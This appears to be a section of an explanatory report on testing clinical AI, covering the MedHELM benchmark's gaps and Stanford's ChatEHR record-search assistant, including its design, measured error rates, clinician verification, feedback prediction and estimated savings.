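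The gap in scores between writing and administration may be smaller than it looks, because the jury could give partial credit on all six note-writing benchmarks, while all five administrative ones compared the output with set answers. Comparing the jury's ratings of the same texts is more informative. On a five-point scale, the individual judges gave averages of 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity but only 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness. Stanford's doctors similarly said that the scribe's drafts read well but left things out.

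DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first in the study, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the public leaderboard with a win rate of 70.3%, just ahead of o4-mini at 69.7%, according to Good Judgment Open (2026). Stronger models have come out since. The rise from 66% to 70.3% does not measure progress, because a win rate also depends on which models are being compared.

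### What benchmarks leave out

*The State of Clinical AI*, a January 2026 report by researchers at Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, warned that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks or controlled tests. These lack the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care (Stanford Medicine, 2026). MedHELM partly addresses this problem by using real records and covering work that exams ignore. However, 15 of its 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each, so a single odd test can determine how a model appears to perform in a whole area.

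Rankings can also change with the task. MedAgentBench, another Stanford test, measures whether AI agents can retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe medicines. In results published by Stanford HAI, o3-mini succeeded at 52% of the tasks and came sixth, although it had tied for first on MedHELM. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked last on MedHELM, came fourth with 62%. These scores are also out of date, but a hospital choosing a model today would still do well to look at results for its intended task and ignore the overall ranking.

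MedHELM's largest omission is that it tests models working alone, without clinicians. The 2023 JAMA article by Shah, Entwistle and Pfeffer had asked for evidence on clinicians and models working together. Bedi and colleagues answer that they first wanted to find the best off-the-shelf models, and that later studies can test those with human experts. That order is reasonable, but it means that even a perfect MedHELM score would not show that a tool helps anyone. The benchmark also does not systematically test whether a model can identify which of its own answers are likely to be wrong, which matters a great deal to a doctor deciding how carefully to check a draft.

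### Who can afford local testing?

Only local testing can fill these gaps, and many hospitals do little of it. In a national sample of US hospitals, just 58.1% monitored their AI after adopting it in 2024, according to the same review that described the COVID-19 model. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most of the institutions interviewed relied on ad hoc methods. One clinical informatician said that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything".

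Even Stanford can assess AI tools only slowly. In 2024 its data science team had enough staff to work on two assessments at a time and finish one stage of one assessment a month, which implies about two months per stage. The team hoped to put three to five projects into use each year. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes money and effort that smaller health systems may not have, and that departments within one hospital may disagree about what counts as success.

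Callahan and colleagues reply that integrating a model is already so expensive that it makes sense to find out first whether it will be useful. They also give away their templates and simulation software, and emergency physicians have drawn on the method in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*. But only the simulation part of the first stage comes as software. For the rest, people have to hold interviews and analyse the hospital's finances.

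Shared benchmarks are far cheaper. Running all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model, and other hospitals can read the results for free. This partly meets Shah's call for cheaper testing, at least for Ehrenfeld's question of whether a tool works. Each hospital still has to pay its own staff to find out whether the tool works there, and to keep checking for as long as it uses the tool.

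## ChatEHR: how it works, how often it errs and what it saves

ChatEHR is Stanford's own system for giving a language model access to a patient's record. Clinicians can use it through a chat window, or the hospital can run an automation, which combines a fixed prompt with specified patient data to perform one task. ChatEHR is harder to test than a scribe or a screening model because clinicians can ask it almost anything about a patient. Stanford Health Care's technology staff built it under the hospital's RAIL procedure. Stanford Medicine says RAISE Health's newsletter has covered ChatEHR, but that coverage does not make it a RAISE Health project.

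Most of the evidence on ChatEHR comes from its builders. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026), by lead author Nigam Shah, Ambers and colleagues, describes the system's design, errors and finances.

### From SecureGPT to the hospital-wide release

On 29 January 2024, Stanford launched SecureGPT, a web tool that let staff use language models on patient information inside the hospital's secure cloud. It eventually offered 18 models from five developers. But staff had to copy text from the record and paste it into the tool, which was impractical for patients with years of notes.

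Between February and October 2024, the team ran two small pilots that fed the record directly to a model. One produced histories of 29 patients for three physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic, and two-thirds of the histories were usable. The other drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, but only one in eight was usable. The team concluded that it needed live access to more kinds of data and help from clinicians to refine the prompts.

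Fifteen people began testing the chat window in January 2025, and about 150 had joined by June. In August the team presented its findings to the hospital's leaders, who approved a wider release. On 9 September 2025, Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practitioners, such as nurse practitioners. Stanford asked them to watch a training video that stressed verifying answers before using them in decisions.

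In the first three months, 1,075 users completed the training, and about 100 used the chat window on a given day. By mid-January 2026 ChatEHR had 1,450 users, according to Trang (2026) in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*. By July it had more than 3,400 users and over 150,000 sessions since launch, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

The session counts may be inflated. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but in their error analysis they count 16,427 conversations and 23,633 answers over the same period. They define a session and a conversation as the same thing, so the 23,000 figure looks like a count of answers.

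### The path of one question

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently. The doctor opens the ChatEHR tab in the patient's record and chooses a time range and the types of data to search, such as notes, lab results or records from other hospitals. The system then fetches the data, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, and converts it into a form a language model can process more easily.

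Next, a routing program counts the tokens and chooses a model. If the record is too long for the model's context window, the most text it can process at once, the system splits the record into pieces, sends them to the model in parallel and assembles the results. It can handle records of up to 20 million tokens this way. Splitting may cause some mistakes, since a model given only part of a patient's history could easily get the order of events wrong.

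A standing instruction tells the model to answer only from the record and to explain when the record lacks the information. The team chose this wording from three versions after one physician scored 150 test answers. The doctor reads the reply and can rate it, ask a follow-up question or start again. About three-quarters of sessions stop after one question.

In ChatEHR's usage logs, most answers took up to 20 seconds and those from large records up to 50, with about two-thirds of the time spent assembling the record. Doctors therefore wait longer than the "sub-second response times" that Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), written by the system's engineers, mentions.

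### How an automation differs from the chat window

The team cannot know in advance what a clinician will ask in the chat window. Shah and colleagues grouped the questions into 849 kinds of medical task, and only ten of the 20 most common matched a task in the MedHELM benchmark. They concluded that benchmarks were not enough for monitoring the chat window. An automation is easier to test because the prompt and the types of data stay the same, so clinicians can prepare a set of records with the right answers. The team reruns this test whenever the underlying model changes.

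Stanford uses seven automations. They screen patients for transfer, hospice care and shared care after surgery, look for surgical infections, sort two kinds of referral and review billing accounts.

The transfer automation helps staff find inpatients who are well enough to move to Sequoia, a unit for less acute cases. It checks each patient's record against the unit's criteria, and case managers then review the likely candidates. According to the Shah Lab, this kind of screening narrows 150 charts to about 30. The team also reports in its paper that staff avoid about 120 chart reviews a day, which saves four hours of work, or two minutes per chart. The lab's page gives five to 20 minutes per chart, which would mean ten to 40 hours a day. The four-hour estimate is safer to use.

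Shah and colleagues give no accuracy figure for this automation because it began before they consistently collected feedback. For other automations, clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated and 77.9% of those for shared surgical care. The infection screen is designed to flag too many patients, and the target is for reviewers to confirm one in ten. Agreement rates cover only flagged patients, so they don't measure how many eligible patients an automation misses.

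### How often the summaries are wrong

The team measured errors by checking the chat window's summaries against patients' records. It counted two kinds of unsupported claims. Hallucinations are claims that nothing in the record supports, and inaccuracies are claims that contradict the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 when the record gives 3.5.

Reading every record by hand would have taken too long, so the team adapted VeriFact, an automated method for checking medical text. Software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest in meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then judges whether the retrieved text supports every clinically relevant fact and briefly explains any failure. A second prompt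 sorts the failures into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

| | Pilot (July 2025) | After release (September to December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Total unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | 50% |

The hallucination rate barely changed. A better system might explain the drop in inaccuracies, but the users and their questions had changed too, and Shah and colleagues give no margin of error. The 719 summaries came from a 10% sample of conversations, so the chat window's summaries alone probably contained around 17,000 unsupported claims in its first 12 weeks.

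The model misstated information in the record (inaccuracies) more than twice as often as it invented information (hallucinations). When the team manually reviewed the pilot's errors, it mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and mistaken care plans, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem.

The method can wrongly flag a true statement if the supporting text is not among the 200 pieces retrieved, a particular risk with very long records. It can also undercount errors when a piece contains several, because the judge explains its verdict on each piece in only one or two sentences and the second prompt counts only the errors named there. It does not catch mistakes copied from the record. It does not count omissions either, so a summary could leave out a dangerous allergy and still get a perfect score. Shah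 and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with the judge's counts.

The second prompt also asks for a rating, from 1 (none) to 5 (death), of the worst harm that an unedited summary could cause. Shah and colleagues do not report these ratings. The ratings would be more useful than the counts, because a wrong date for an old scan and a wrong drug dose each add one to the total.

There is also no human error rate for comparison. When Trang asked whether ChatEHR's rates were high or low, Shah replied, "Nobody knows." A tired doctor skimming 400 pages of notes makes mistakes too, perhaps more than two per summary.

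### Will clinicians keep checking?

Stanford released the chat window knowing that a typical summary contained errors, so its safety depends heavily on clinicians verifying the answers. Of 114 people who gave feedback on the training video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool, but this measures satisfaction with the training, not whether clinicians verify the answers.

Wachter objected, according to Stanford University, that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. This could happen with ChatEHR even though half of its summaries contain at least two unsupported claims, which a careful reader should keep finding. A doctor who stops checking also stops finding errors, so the tool seems more reliable than it is. Checking a summary fully also means reading the record, which is the work the doctor hoped to avoid. Most users will probably verify a few important facts and trust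 the rest.

Shah and colleagues share some of this worry, warning that "verification behaviors may erode" as users get used to AI-generated text. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents but do not report any figures for this.

Their main planned remedy is to add citations that link each fact to its exact place in the record, along with warnings on highly uncertain answers. Stanford University (2025) listed citations as "in development" when it announced the pilot in June 2025, and they were still planned when the team's paper came out in early 2026. The Shah Lab's description of the chat window, last edited in August 2026, does not mention them. There is no public sign that Stanford has added citations, though it may have done so without announcing it.

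Similar tools at other hospitals already cited their sources. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero links its facts to the original note or test result, Trang reports. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Duke's assistant, Scout, gives a citation for every claim. They manually reviewed 187 of Scout's claims in a trial and found nothing fabricated, although a sample that small could miss an error rate of about 1%. Citations make checking a summary faster, but a doctor still has to click on them, and they don't show what the summary leaves out.

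### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Hospitals could also use clinicians' ratings to find bad answers, but few clinicians leave any. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rated answers in the first three months, and two-thirds of their ratings were positive. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that a Brussels hospital with a similar assistant received less feedback once the tool became routine.

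In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to learn as much as possible from such sparse ratings. They studied an assistant in the records system of an academic medical centre, but do not say that it is ChatEHR. Nigam Shah is a co-author and the dates fit ChatEHR's release, but that is not enough evidence to treat the results as ChatEHR's.

Clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, and 878 of these were suitable for the study. Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, before the assistant wrote its answer, whether a clinician would give it a thumbs-down. The statistical model used the wording of the question, the clinician's role and department, and which language model would reply. They then tested it on ratings from 19 later weeks, retraining it each week.

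The model achieved an AUROC of 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), which means it had about a 72% chance of giving a randomly chosen rejected answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. A version that used only the question's wording reached about 0.62, so knowing who was asking helped considerably.

This is hard to turn into a useful warning. At its most cautious setting, the model flagged 25 answers, 22 of which clinicians had rejected, but it missed the other 146 rejected answers. At the opposite extreme, it caught 167 of the 168 rejected answers but also flagged 248 of the 259 accepted ones, so the warning would appear on 97% of answers and clinicians would soon ignore it.

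Rejection is also not the same as error. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician called a summary "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented." The physicians may have needed more detail, or the nurse practitioners may have checked less closely, but the ratings don't show which.

### What ChatEHR saves

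Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves about $2.2 million a year. They assume that each question saves ten minutes of searching the chart. A hundred daily users asking three questions each would then save 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, a day. At $120 an hour, the median pay for physicians in California, that comes to $6,000 a day and $2.19 million over 365 days.

The ten-minute saving is the weakest part of the estimate because nobody measured it. Halving it would halve the total. It also has to be the time saved after a doctor checks the answer, so Stanford cannot count on the full saving if doctors check thoroughly. Using 250 working days instead of 365 would reduce the estimate to $1.5 million. The hourly rate is probably too high, since the users included residents, who earn far less than senior physicians.

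Even the corrected amount would not appear in the hospital's accounts, because doctors are paid the same however quickly they find a test result. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. But running the language models costs only about 16 cents a query, or $20,000 a year, excluding the staff who built and maintain the system.

Trang describes the larger estimate, $6 million in the first year, as additional revenue from the automations, so most of it is not a saving. It comes largely from faster transfers, which free beds for other patients. For the Sequoia automation, Shah and colleagues estimate $2.4 million to $3.3 million in revenue from 1,700 transfers a year, but only about $100,000 in saved staff time. The number of transfers comes from actual use, but the revenue is a projection, and it is unclear how many of these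 patients would have moved anyway. Patients and insurers pay this revenue, although the patients who get the freed beds may benefit.

In June 2025, VentureBeat reported that Michael Pfeffer, the hospital's chief information officer, had said at a conference that ChatEHR cut chart-review time by 40% for emergency physicians taking over patients, based on early pilot results. Shah and colleagues do not include this figure in their paper, and there seems to be no published study behind it. The Shah Lab's page also lists a 40% reduction in chart review, but for the infection automation.

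Pfeffer's figure is at least plausible. In Duke's randomized trial across seven specialties, clinicians using Scout finished their tasks in 37.6% less time, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Scout is a different tool, tested on different tasks, so the result cannot confirm the figure, but it shows that Stanford could measure the benefit properly with a similar trial.

Some benefits would be hard to capture in any trial. During the pilot, almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify the type of cancer in a patient's lymph node. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led specialists to a definite answer. A case like this may matter more to a patient than thousands of saved minutes, but nobody knows how common such cases are.

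### Building or buying

Shah argues that hospitals should build these systems themselves. Stanford already runs about 1,500 IT systems, and Shah told Trang that every new product brings its own integration work, updates and commercial aims. Three full-time employees built a prototype of ChatEHR in about four months and now maintain it, but they work within an IT department of 900, and the team thanks another 110 people in its paper for their contributions. Few hospitals could match that support, though Shah has offered Stanford's help to those that have the staff to try building their own.

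Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at Sutter Health, expected chat to become a standard part of EHR software and warned that building it takes significant engineering and constant maintenance. In January 2026 Epic told Trang that it would release its own chat feature within months and was working on a tool that would let customers build automations. Shah agreed that Stanford would not build its own if Epic's tools were good enough and cost nothing extra, but doubted that Epic would make automations for Stanford's particular needs.

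Hospitals can now also connect ChatGPT to their Epic records. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (1 September 2026) describes answers that cite the supporting parts of the chart. In OpenAI's evaluation, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe. This figure cannot be compared with ChatEHR's error counts, because a response can contain a wrong date and still be safe.

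Stanford Health Care was not among OpenAI's launch partners. Its sister organisation, Stanford Medicine Children's Health, had run its own internal chatbot for more than a year but was beginning to adopt OpenAI's healthcare product in 2026, according to the trade magazine 24x7.
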